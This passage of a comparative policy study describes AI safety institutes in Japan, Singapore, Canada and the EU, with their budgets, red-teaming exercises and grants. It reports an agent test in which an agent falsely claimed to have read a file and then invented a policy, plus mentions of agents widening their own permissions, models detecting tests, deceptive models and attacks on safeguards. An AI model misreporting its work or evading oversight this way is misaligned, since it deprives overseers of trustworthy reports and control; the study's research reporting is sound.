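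The institute's way of establishing what is safe is more distinctive. Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* does not cover Japan, so there is no ready description of the country's civic epistemology to compare. But the institute has repeatedly preferred measures that companies, researchers and officials develop together. *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (Sekine, 2025) presented one such effort, a shared Japanese safety benchmark. Sekine argued that developers can't impose a definition of safety because users ultimately decide. In his project, developers turn general guidelines into test questions and then offer them to the public for judgement. Murakami contrasts this "Japan model" with Britain and the United States, where she thinks governments have built their own ability to evaluate. Singapore also gives companies testing tools, but she groups it with countries that rely on open-source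 and research communities.

The benchmark may only reflect what the companies it is supposed to judge can agree on. Firms that help write a test know what is in it and have reasons to make it easy enough to pass. But Japanese companies are more likely to use a test they helped design, which matters because officials have no power to compel them.

### A turn towards security

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, wanted the government to do more testing itself. On 19 December she told two ministers to gather staff from across government, industry and universities and to aim for an institute of 200 people, the size of Britain's. She asked them to take every precaution over "AI security". Four days later, the Basic Plan called only for an immediate doubling of staff. In May 2026 Murakami planned to expand the institute from 30 people to about 60.

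The institute's staff now want it to evaluate AI independently. According to their annual report, they intend to build a testing environment for third-party evaluation and then use it to examine how people could misuse frontier models. They will also collect information on AI incidents and share it with other parts of government. Under the new mission that Murakami presented, the institute would spread trustworthy products, promote Japanese-led standards and help deter threats to national security.

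This does not follow from Society 5.0 or METI's ordinary work. Takaichi gave public anxiety about AI as her reason, and officials soon became worried about cyberattacks in particular. In May Murakami cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its skill at cyberattacks, and noted that the British institute had already tested a range of models. By June the government was revising the Basic Plan, six months after adopting it. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft emphasised cyberattacks and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. As in Britain and the United States, a change of leader and more capable models explain the timing better than the national vision does.

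The institute added AI agents to its evaluation guide in July 2026. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), staff extracted more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents and sorted them by impact and by the part of an agent they concerned. This led to two new evaluation perspectives, on autonomous behaviour and on interaction with the outside world. Under the guide, evaluators should check, for instance, whether they can observe and control an agent that tries to delete files or give itself wider permissions. If the agent operates a robot, they should also check that it will not injure people or damage things nearby.

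These are modest, practical versions of the loss-of-control problem. The institute added them to its existing six-element framework and still expects developers and providers to do most of the testing. The additions also fit Society 5.0 fairly well, since that older vision included care robots that act on their own. However, checking that a company can stop its agent from deleting files is a much narrower task than finding out whether the strongest models could evade human control.

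Some of the new testing capacity is growing outside the institute. In October 2026 one of its partners, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, announced another public-private project, with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) describes a platform that will keep testing generative AI with borderline questions. The three organisations hope to have it running in the next financial year.

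Takaichi's public statements have gone further than the institute's work. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that on 9 November she told the meeting that cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges requiring international cooperation, and said Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. She did not sign the meeting's final document, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

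Two weeks later her government was preparing to put AI into Japan's three main national security documents. It wants Japan to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The outline calls for less dependence on foreign AI, heavy investment in automated driving and other AI that acts in the physical world, and technology so good that other countries cannot do without it. Society 5.0 included many of the same machines, but mainly to look after an ageing population. If the new documents set the institute's priorities, it will have to test foreign frontier models on which Japan still depends, and it will need their developers' cooperation. One of those developers, Anthropic, signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025.

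## Singapore: testing as a basis for trust and trade

Singapore depends on AI from foreign companies even more than Japan does. It has about six million people and no company among the leading model developers, and its economy relies on trade, finance and foreign investment. Its governments have long believed that a country like this can profit from a new technology by being a good place to use it.

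Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, launched the Smart Nation programme in 2014 to bring digital technology into transport, housing, health care and public services. Singapore's first National AI Strategy, released in November 2019, set out five projects, including ones on freight planning, chronic disease and border clearance. It aimed to make Singapore a place for companies from any country to develop and test AI and sell it to the world.

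The second strategy came out on 4 December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Malay Mail (2023) reported that the strategy envisioned a country where the world's top AI creators would gather and start-ups could experiment quickly within "a trusted regulatory environment". According to Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, the government wanted 15,000 AI practitioners, much more computing power, and wider use of government data. HR Asia's *Singapore aims to become the place where world's best AI talents gather* quotes officials calling AI "indispensable" to the country's prosperity and global relevance.

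Most governments say that people will use AI more if they trust it. Singapore's government also treated trust as something a small country could offer foreign companies and their customers, as it already offered reliable courts and an efficient port.

Singapore had tools for building trust in AI before it had a safety institute. The Model AI Governance Framework of January 2019 gave companies voluntary advice on matters such as when a person should review an AI system's decision. In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that both promotes and regulates the digital economy, added AI Verify. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI rules, describes it as a framework and toolkit for checking an AI system's performance against ethical principles. A company runs the tests on its own system and can show the report to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does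 not certify that a system is safe.

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and two years before the institute. Officials therefore linked testing to trust before the institute existed, rather than inventing the link later to justify it.

### A research centre with a second job

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University also dates from 2022. The government presented it together with AI Verify in IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. The centre researches "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data without exposing private details. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, argued that Singapore should invest in tools to deal with the new risks that would emerge as technology changed (iTnews Asia, *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*).

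IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre S$50 million from October 2022. Araujo and colleagues list $37 million for Singapore, which appears to be the same sum in US dollars. The money was meant to pay for research, market-ready products, a place for businesses to experiment with data sharing, and the training of 100 specialists, so that figure is a poor guide to what Singapore spends on AI safety.

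IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). It was the second day of the AI summit in Seoul, where several governments agreed to connect their institutes. A country without an institute risked being left out, and designating an existing centre was a quick and cheap way to get one. The summit probably explains the date and the choice of centre better than any long-standing vision does.

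The designation gave the centre an international role and a wider subject. It was now supposed to work on gaps in the science of AI safety, bring Singapore's researchers together, cooperate with institutes abroad, and supply scientific advice for the country's AI policy. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page lists four initial areas of interest:

- testing and evaluation;
- safe design, development and deployment of models;
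- content assurance, which includes ways of telling whether AI produced an image or a text;
- governance and policy.

IMDA has overall responsibility for the institute's work, develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre leads the technical research, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page. An event notice from the Newcastle Research and Innovation Institute (2024) listed Lam Kwok Yan, a professor at the university, as executive director of both the centre and the institute.

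The institute now focuses its technical tests on AI agents and on how well AI works across languages and cultures. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking. Its description of this work does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, which were central to the British and American institutes from the start.

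### Looking for bias in nine countries

IMDA's first large red-teaming exercise illustrates Singapore's approach. In November 2024, IMDA brought 54 experts in language, culture and society to Singapore from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and Vietnam. They tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), produced with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence, describes the method in enough detail for others to copy it.

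The experts first met online and chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. The Indian group put caste first, the South Koreans included physical appearance, and the Singaporeans chose race, religion and social class. A widely used American test of bias covers neither caste nor the respect for age that the Vietnamese group wanted to examine.

The testers then had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to hack the model. In one of IMDA's sample prompts, an employee has heard that a new colleague may soon become pregnant, doubts that the company should keep her, and asks how to raise this with the boss. Testers flagged any reply they considered biased and explained why. They earned three points for getting a biased reply with one prompt, two with two prompts, and one with three. IMDA wanted short exchanges because it planned to turn them into automated tests.

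One tester asked the model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one jailed for gambling, one for drunkenness and one for drugs, and to give the men suitable names. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Each choice matched a local stereotype, and a tester who did not know Singapore might not have noticed the stereotypes.

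Trained annotators then decided which of the flagged replies really were biased.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that testers flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Replies that annotators accepted as biased | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA took the gap as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English. That is plausible, because developers do much of their safety training in English. But the percentages do not measure how often the models were biased, since they leave out replies that nobody flagged. The graders also differed. Staff connected with IMDA judged the English replies, while an annotator from each country judged those in that country's language. The local annotators may have recognised more stereotypes or applied a looser standard.

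Testers got 86 percent of the accepted replies with a single prompt, but the scoring system rewarded them for using only one. Some questions were also leading. When a tester asked which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime and insisted on an answer, the model may just have picked the group named first. IMDA acknowledges this and other problems, and calls the results indicative.

The method is therefore more useful than the numbers. No institute has staff who know the insults and stereotypes of nine countries, but an institute can give local experts a common procedure.

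Singapore was expanding its work on a subject that two larger countries were dropping. Teo presented the report in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to the testing company Resaro's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* page. The next day, at the same summit, Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and by the end of the week Britain excluded bias from its institute's work.

### Testing applications and selling assurance

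A second exercise, in January 2026, tested applications rather than models. Most people use models only through applications, which can fail even if the model behaves well. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's documents, some filters and perhaps a connection to customer accounts. More than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to make simulated applications reveal hidden information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) found that the same request could cause a leak on one occasion and be blocked on another, and that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most types of attack.

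Singapore also wants testing to become a business. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot scheme for testing AI applications that companies already use. On 18 May 2026 Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testing firms. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the programme, which is meant to help companies find competent outsiders to attack their products before customers use them. The Economic Development Board, whose job is to attract foreign investment, also describes it on its website, in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

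The government has also tried to turn its testing methods into international rules. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, at a meeting in Singapore of more than 35 national standards bodies. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint release by IMDA and the agency that helps Singaporean firms export, says the standard builds on AI Verify and IMDA's other testing tools. If other countries adopt it, a company could test a product once in Singapore and use the results abroad. Singapore is too small to impose its rules on foreign companies, as the EU can, so it has more to gain from helping to write international ones.

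### Agents that leak data

A standard of this kind assumes that two competent testers will get similar results. The institute's work on AI agents suggests that testing has not yet reached that point. In an exercise that it reported in January 2026, it worked with South Korea's institute to test whether agents could do routine office tasks without leaking confidential information. One agent handled refunds, and another set up accounts and meetings for new employees. The tests covered normal work, with nobody attacking the agents.

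Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs across the two institutes. Another language model judged the results against a checklist, and people reviewed a tenth of the runs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs that met every condition.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, South Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, South Korea |
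|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Even the best model did the whole job correctly and safely in well under half of its runs. In one case, an agent could not open the file containing the company's data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the file. It then made up a policy and followed it.

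The two institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores for the best model differed nearly fivefold on the strictest measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in how the two teams set up the exercise and the software around each model. A buyer who saw only the Singaporean figure would think much better of Model A than one who saw only the Korean figure. The human reviewers also disagreed with the automated judge on 18 percent of the safety scores they checked.

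The testers also found that an agent can look safe because it fails before reaching the step where it could leak anything. In South Korea's runs, 82 percent of the safety conditions for Model C did not apply for this reason. The testers excluded these conditions from the safety scores, and a standard for testing agents would have to specify this exclusion.

The institutes conclude in a fuller report on their joint work that agents can complete a task and still mishandle data. The report is listed on the same web page as Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The government has also used agents in its own offices, in a four-month trial with Google that included checking government websites. DPEX Network's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks* reports that the trial found security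 and privacy problems as well as savings.

Data leaks are a natural subject for the host centre, which began with privacy technology, and a common worry for companies thinking of using agents. These two reasons explain the choice without reference to a national vision.

### Americans and Chinese in the same room

Singapore deals with more extreme risks mainly by bringing other people together to discuss them. On 26 April 2025 it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who agreed on a list of research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its contributors, as well as from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part, but nobody from the American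 centre did. No government signed the document, and the contributors spoke only for themselves.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides technical research on AI safety into three areas. *Risk assessment* means estimating how likely and severe a harm is, which requires better tests, forecasts, and ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it. *Development* covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way, and verifying the result. *Control* means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

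The case for cooperation rests on what Song and colleagues call "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms confidence in flying generally. AI developers might likewise share methods for assessing risk, which give little commercial advantage. The comparison is weaker for some safety research. A better test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, for instance, could also help a government that wants to carry them out.

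Singapore was a good host for several reasons. It has long tried to avoid choosing between China, its largest trading partner, and the United States, a close defence partner. It had also hosted Donald Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018. In April 2025, the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other to more than 100 percent, so a meeting in either country would have been awkward. Many of the researchers were also already in Singapore that week for one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning.

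Agreement was also easier because the participants discussed technical research and left out policy, so they did not have to argue about export controls on chips or who should be allowed to build the most powerful models. But this also made the agreement less demanding, since listing research topics does not commit anyone to paying for the research.

A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, including representatives of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the leading American companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It warned that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", and that test results are harder to trust when models recognise that they are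 being tested.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about agents' reliability as one of the main obstacles to their adoption, so safety research also helps business. Singapore's own view of AI is very similar, but the idea is common enough in the industry that it may not have come from the host country.

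### Does trade explain the mandate?

Commercial interest alone could explain much of this. The Digital Trust Centre's stated purpose is to help industry adopt digital technology and make Singapore a "trusted hub in the digital economy". IMDA lists "Economic Developer" first among its three roles, before regulator and promoter of digital inclusion. The agencies for exports and foreign investment both publicise the testing schemes. In its May 2026 update to the AI strategy, the Singapore government (2026) said its vision was unchanged. For national AI projects, it chose four sectors, including finance and advanced manufacturing, that together produce about 40 percent of the country's GDP. The government wants the world's best companies to "develop, test, and scale" their products in Singapore.

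Singapore's reputation for reliable institutions also made specialising in testing more attractive, and the government had been building on that reputation with voluntary tools since 2019. Commercial interest alone does not lead a government to specialise in testing. The United Arab Emirates also wants to be a centre for AI, but it has put its money mainly into data centres and its own models.

The work on race and religion is even harder to explain by trade. Since the riots of 1964, Singapore's governments have treated peace between its Chinese, Malay and Indian communities as a condition of the country's survival, and have used housing quotas and strict speech laws to protect it. A chatbot that makes the Malay prisoner a drug user bears on this concern. But regional languages also have commercial value. Companies need products that work across the region, and the government funds SEA-LION,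 a family of models for Southeast Asian languages and one of the four that IMDA tested in 2024. The studies of emotional dependence have a less obvious commercial use, but the institute has said little about their results.

Singapore's leaders have told citizens since independence in 1965 that a small country with no natural resources survives by being useful to others. If that is the national vision, commercial interest is part of it rather than a rival explanation for the institute's mandate, and separating the two may be a mistake. A change of government helped to separate them in Britain and the United States, but the same party has ruled Singapore since independence.

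Trust and trade would conflict if an honest test result threatened to drive business away. Google DeepMind and Microsoft's research arm both have bases in Singapore, which the Singapore government counts as a success of its strategy, and OpenAI helped build a chatbot for its public services. When the institute tested agents with South Korea, it called the models A, B and C, as in earlier joint tests. Anonymity makes it easier for institutes to work together and stay on good terms with companies, but a firm choosing an agent to handle its personnel files cannot tell from the results which one to avoid.

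## Canada: a research programme in a country of AI pioneers

Canada's reputation in AI comes from its scientists. In the 1990s and 2000s, when most researchers had lost interest in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal kept working on them. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity supported by governments and private donors, funded some of their work. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a neural network to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies around the world adopted their approach, deep learning.

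Justin Trudeau's government built a policy on this history in 2017. Its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy, gave CIFAR C$125 million to attract researchers and support institutes in three cities: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The strategy dealt mainly with research and talent, as the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University points out, and much less with getting businesses to use AI.

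The other half of the Canadian vision was responsible AI. In December 2018 the Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, after workshops with hundreds of citizens and experts. Its ten principles include privacy, democratic participation, diversity and prudence. The declaration is better evidence than a government strategy that people outside government shared the vision, because it came from a university, though the workshop participants were probably not typical Canadians. Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025) quotes Catherine Régis, a law professor at the same university who now co-directs the safety institute's research programme, calling responsible AI "the signature of the Canadian AI ecosystem".

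One might predict from these two documents that Canada's safety institute would fund academics, publish openly and count harm to democracy and minorities as a safety problem, and it does all three. But any government that already had CIFAR and three AI institutes would have been tempted to use them, whatever its vision of AI.

### Fifty million dollars in two streams

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, first showed interest in a Canadian institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The federal budget of April 2024 set aside money for it, and he launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives its initial budget as C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, less than even the American centre receives.

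The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. An ISED office oversees the research agenda and works with foreign partners, while other organisations do most of the research, in two streams. CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half the total, to fund projects that researchers propose themselves. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, works on government priorities such as cybersecurity and on joint projects with institutes abroad.

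Ministers left the subject of this research fairly open. At the launch they named disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), which briefed Champagne for questions in Parliament two weeks later, added biological weapons and the difficulty of making capable systems follow human aims. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that officials had still not decided which risks the institute would test for, or whether it would ask to see models before their release. The British institute, by contrast, had published its four priority areas at its founding.

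Researchers made many of the decisions that ministers had left open. CIFAR (2024) took its first priorities from the international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs. Most members of the council that guides the programme came from the three national institutes and the National Research Council. Bengio also founded Mila, which hosted the launch, and he received one of the first ten grants. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and his grant was only C$100,000, but the people who shaped the programme still came largely from the research community it funds.

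This arrangement means CIFAR can support researchers from many disciplines, including chemistry, sociology and economics, without hiring them. Its smaller grants each pay for up to two postdoctoral researchers, who may stay in AI safety. The programme's results are generally public, so other scientists can check them.

This arrangement is poorly suited to testing unreleased models. A developer that shares one usually wants an answer within weeks, from a few people who can keep it confidential. CIFAR closed its first call for proposals on 27 February 2025 and announced the winners on 4 June, and the projects then had a year to run. By the time an academic team publishes its findings, the developer may have replaced the model. Computing power is also limited. Nicolas Papernot, the programme's other co-director, told Lowey that the government's C$2 billion for AI computing was "really just keeping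 us afloat". He suggested using cryptography to make developers bear more of the cost of testing and monitoring their own systems.

The National Research Council is better placed to do quick tests, but it started late. In a job advertisement, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, it sought someone to set up a laboratory, funded by the institute, that would evaluate frontier models at scale. Applications closed on 8 June 2026, almost 19 months after the institute's launch. The salary was roughly C$120,000 to C$168,000, far below what leading AI companies pay, and candidates had to be bilingual. They needed only basic security screening, which does not give access to classified information. That is enough for standard benchmarks, but probably not for the most sensitive tests of whether models can help with weapons. The council also wanted someone who knew tools such as Inspect, from the British institute,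 and Moonshot, from Singapore, so the laboratory does not have to build everything itself.

### What the grants pay for

In February 2025, Papernot and Régis said the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, before turning to threats to humanity's survival. CIFAR's later descriptions of its grants give a rough indication of whether it followed that order.

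By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes the first ten. Two larger research networks followed in November 2025. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, covers four more, and Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, covers another eight. The awards come to roughly C$4 million. CIFAR does not sort them by type of risk, but their main subjects divide approximately like this:

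| Main subject | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and human control of advanced AI | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Misinformation, synthetic media and manipulation | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Reliability, security and privacy of systems in use | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Bias, rights and social values | 1 | 3 | 4 |

About three in ten projects concern frontier risk, though the boundary is unclear. A strict count might include only three projects, leaving out basic research and work on agents in ordinary workplaces. A broader count could reach nine by adding a project that automates attacks on language models' safeguards and another on how programmers keep control of AI that writes code.

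The alignment projects are ambitious for their size. Bengio's team is training AI to infer the hidden reasons behind what a model produces, which might lead to a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is investigating whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to deceive people. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to estimate how often models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails once in a million requests, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but with millions of users the model would fail every day.

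The British and American institutes concentrated their early tests on how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. None of the 24 projects mainly measures this. In the project closest to chemical risk, Alán Aspuru-Guzik at the University of Toronto is designing safeguards against accidents in automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aeroplane's black box.

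The four alignment projects of 2026 also belong to an international scheme that the British institute leads. Canada's institute put C$1 million into it through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Only three of the 20 projects outside the scheme are mainly about alignment or control. Canada's own calls for proposals therefore produced a programme focused mostly on everyday and social harms, and the British partnership shifted it towards frontier risk.

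Some of the social projects are distinctly Canadian. One team is combining the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources with the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, an Indigenous constitution, to design a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI. Another is testing in English and French whether AI can correct people's false beliefs. These choices fit the Montreal Declaration, and neither the host department nor the small budget required them, which gives some support to the imaginary as an explanation. However, CIFAR had aimed the 2026 round at the social sciences and humanities before any researcher applied, so its choice of fields also influenced which projects were proposed.

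The work on disinformation also has a simpler explanation. In January 2025 a public inquiry into foreign interference in Canadian politics warned that AI could make disinformation worse, and Régis mentioned its report when she presented the research programme. One of the first ten grants went to a tool for detecting foreign influence campaigns.

Less is public about the other stream. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) reports 13 projects at the National Research Council, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents and benchmarks, but does not break them down by subject. A full count of the institute's work might therefore look different.

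### A minister for adoption

When Champagne launched the institute, he presented it as part of a larger plan that included a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill, which the government had introduced in 2022, would have put legal duties on companies with high-impact AI systems. It was still in committee when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended its passage. The institute had no regulatory powers of its own and was left with a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

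Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March and won the April election. He appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as the country's first AI minister. In his first speech as minister that June, Solomon said Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and should do more to gain economically from AI. The speech came days after CIFAR announced its first grants. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* reported that Régis admitted the wider move towards adoption worried her, but thought Canada could use its research strength as soft power.

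The change was smaller than it sounded. Champagne had also presented the institute in 2024 as a way to increase AI adoption and productivity. The briefing notes for the two ministers differ mostly in the order of their points. Champagne's suggested answer began with the need to keep the most powerful systems safe, while Solomon's began with the technology's promise, followed by its risks and the importance of public trust. Officials kept a reference to biological weapons in the background section but dropped a passage on aligning AI with human aims.

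Solomon soon found a use for the institute that had little to do with adoption. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. iNFOnews reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT but that she had a second account. Solomon told the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down". After a meeting in March, the government said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office.

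By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but it does not appear to have published one. Answering the request required an investigator. The government had set up the institute to fund research, and the National Research Council had not yet hired the head of its testing laboratory. OpenAI still gave the institute access, although the institute could not compel it to. Political pressure after a tragedy can evidently achieve some of what a law would, but it is a poor basis for routine testing.

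Access to the strongest models also depended on the minister. In the Senate, a senator asked Solomon whether he had sought a place for Canadian agencies in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its restricted Mythos model to find security flaws. He replied that he had met the company's leaders that morning and discussed it, along with their safety procedures.

Carney launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, with a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, calls trust the plan's "north star" and describes safety as the most fundamental form of trust. Ministers promise another C$50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, expand technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of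 AI models. They also plan a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and new laws on privacy and online safety. The passage on the institute does not mention legal powers.

The strategy includes C$2.3 billion in spending, according to Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. The institute's share is therefore about 2 percent, the same as its share of the C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget. By that measure, two years of talk about adoption did not reduce safety's share, which was already small. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported complaints from Conservatives and independent experts that the strategy was "very short on details". The strategy does not specify how many models the institute will test, or which ones.

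The older vision is still evident in the new text. Ministers write that "Canada helped invent modern AI" and name Hinton, Bengio and Richard Sutton as the field's three "godfathers". The third is usually Yann LeCun, a French scientist who built his career in the United States. Sutton works in Edmonton, so the Canadian list includes one godfather from each city with a national institute.

Ordinary Canadians seem less enthusiastic. The same document ranks the country 42nd of 47 for trust in AI and reports that half of Canadians consider it a threat to humanity. Many Canadians may be proud of the pioneers, but the confidence in AI that the government wants to build on that pride is not yet "collectively held". Hinton and Bengio are among the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control, so Canadians who admire them have a reason to fear AI.

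### Keeping the word "safety"

The Canadian institute kept its name even though the minister's emphasis had changed. The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, though Britain's institute went on doing much the same work. The names are a poor guide to the three governments' commitment to safety, since Canada's institute had the least capacity to test a frontier model.

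A new name is evidence of what a government wants to be seen doing. Carney belonged to the party that had founded Canada's institute, unlike the politicians who renamed the British and American ones, so he had less reason to disown it. He may also have wanted not to appear to follow Donald Trump, who was imposing tariffs on Canada and talking of annexing it. After American officials urged other countries not to regulate AI, Solomon insisted in September 2026 that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms", as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*. But no minister seems to have given this as a reason for keeping the name.

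The institute's name is even weaker evidence because the French version uses *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. In the English version of the founding announcement, Champagne calls it the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", presumably because someone translated his words from French. If Canada had followed Britain in changing "Safety" to "Security", the French name could have stayed the same.

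Inertia is another possible explanation. In July 2026, ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* web page still used the old name of the international network the institute belongs to, seven months after the members changed it. The most informative item on the page was the institute's first blog post, about what evaluators should disclose when they publish test results.

The difference in name between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute has not prevented joint work. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) uses "security" in its title and names both institutes. A month later Canada joined other countries and several leading developers in signing an international declaration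 on AI "safety and security" (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

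## The European Union and France: evaluation joined to law

Canada's institute saw OpenAI's safety protocols only after a minister had threatened the company. The European Union's AI Office can legally require developers to provide documents and, if necessary, access to a model. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer that refuses. None of the British, American, Japanese, Singaporean or Canadian bodies has this power.

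The EU's legal power to evaluate AI comes from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. France has to follow the act like every other member state, but it has also set up its own institute, which has no legal powers and a rather different purpose.

### AI as a product

The EU grew out of a common market, and much of its law exists to let goods cross borders. A toy manufacturer checks its product against common safety requirements, marks it with the letters CE and can then sell it in every member state. In April 2021 the Commission proposed similar rules for AI. Companies would have to check "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before selling them, and the EU would ban a few uses. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the act as an extension of the product-safety framework, which general-purpose AI did not fit well. Smuha (2025)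 writes in *The European Union’s AI Act* that the act has two aims, a harmonised and competitive single market and the protection of core EU values.

Both aims are older than the draft. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", based on fundamental rights. The group wanted AI to respect human autonomy, prevent harm, treat people fairly and be explicable. It also hoped that ethics would give European companies an advantage, which it called "responsible competitiveness". Lawmakers cited these guidelines in the preamble to the act, so the link between vision and mandate is better documented in the EU than in most countries.

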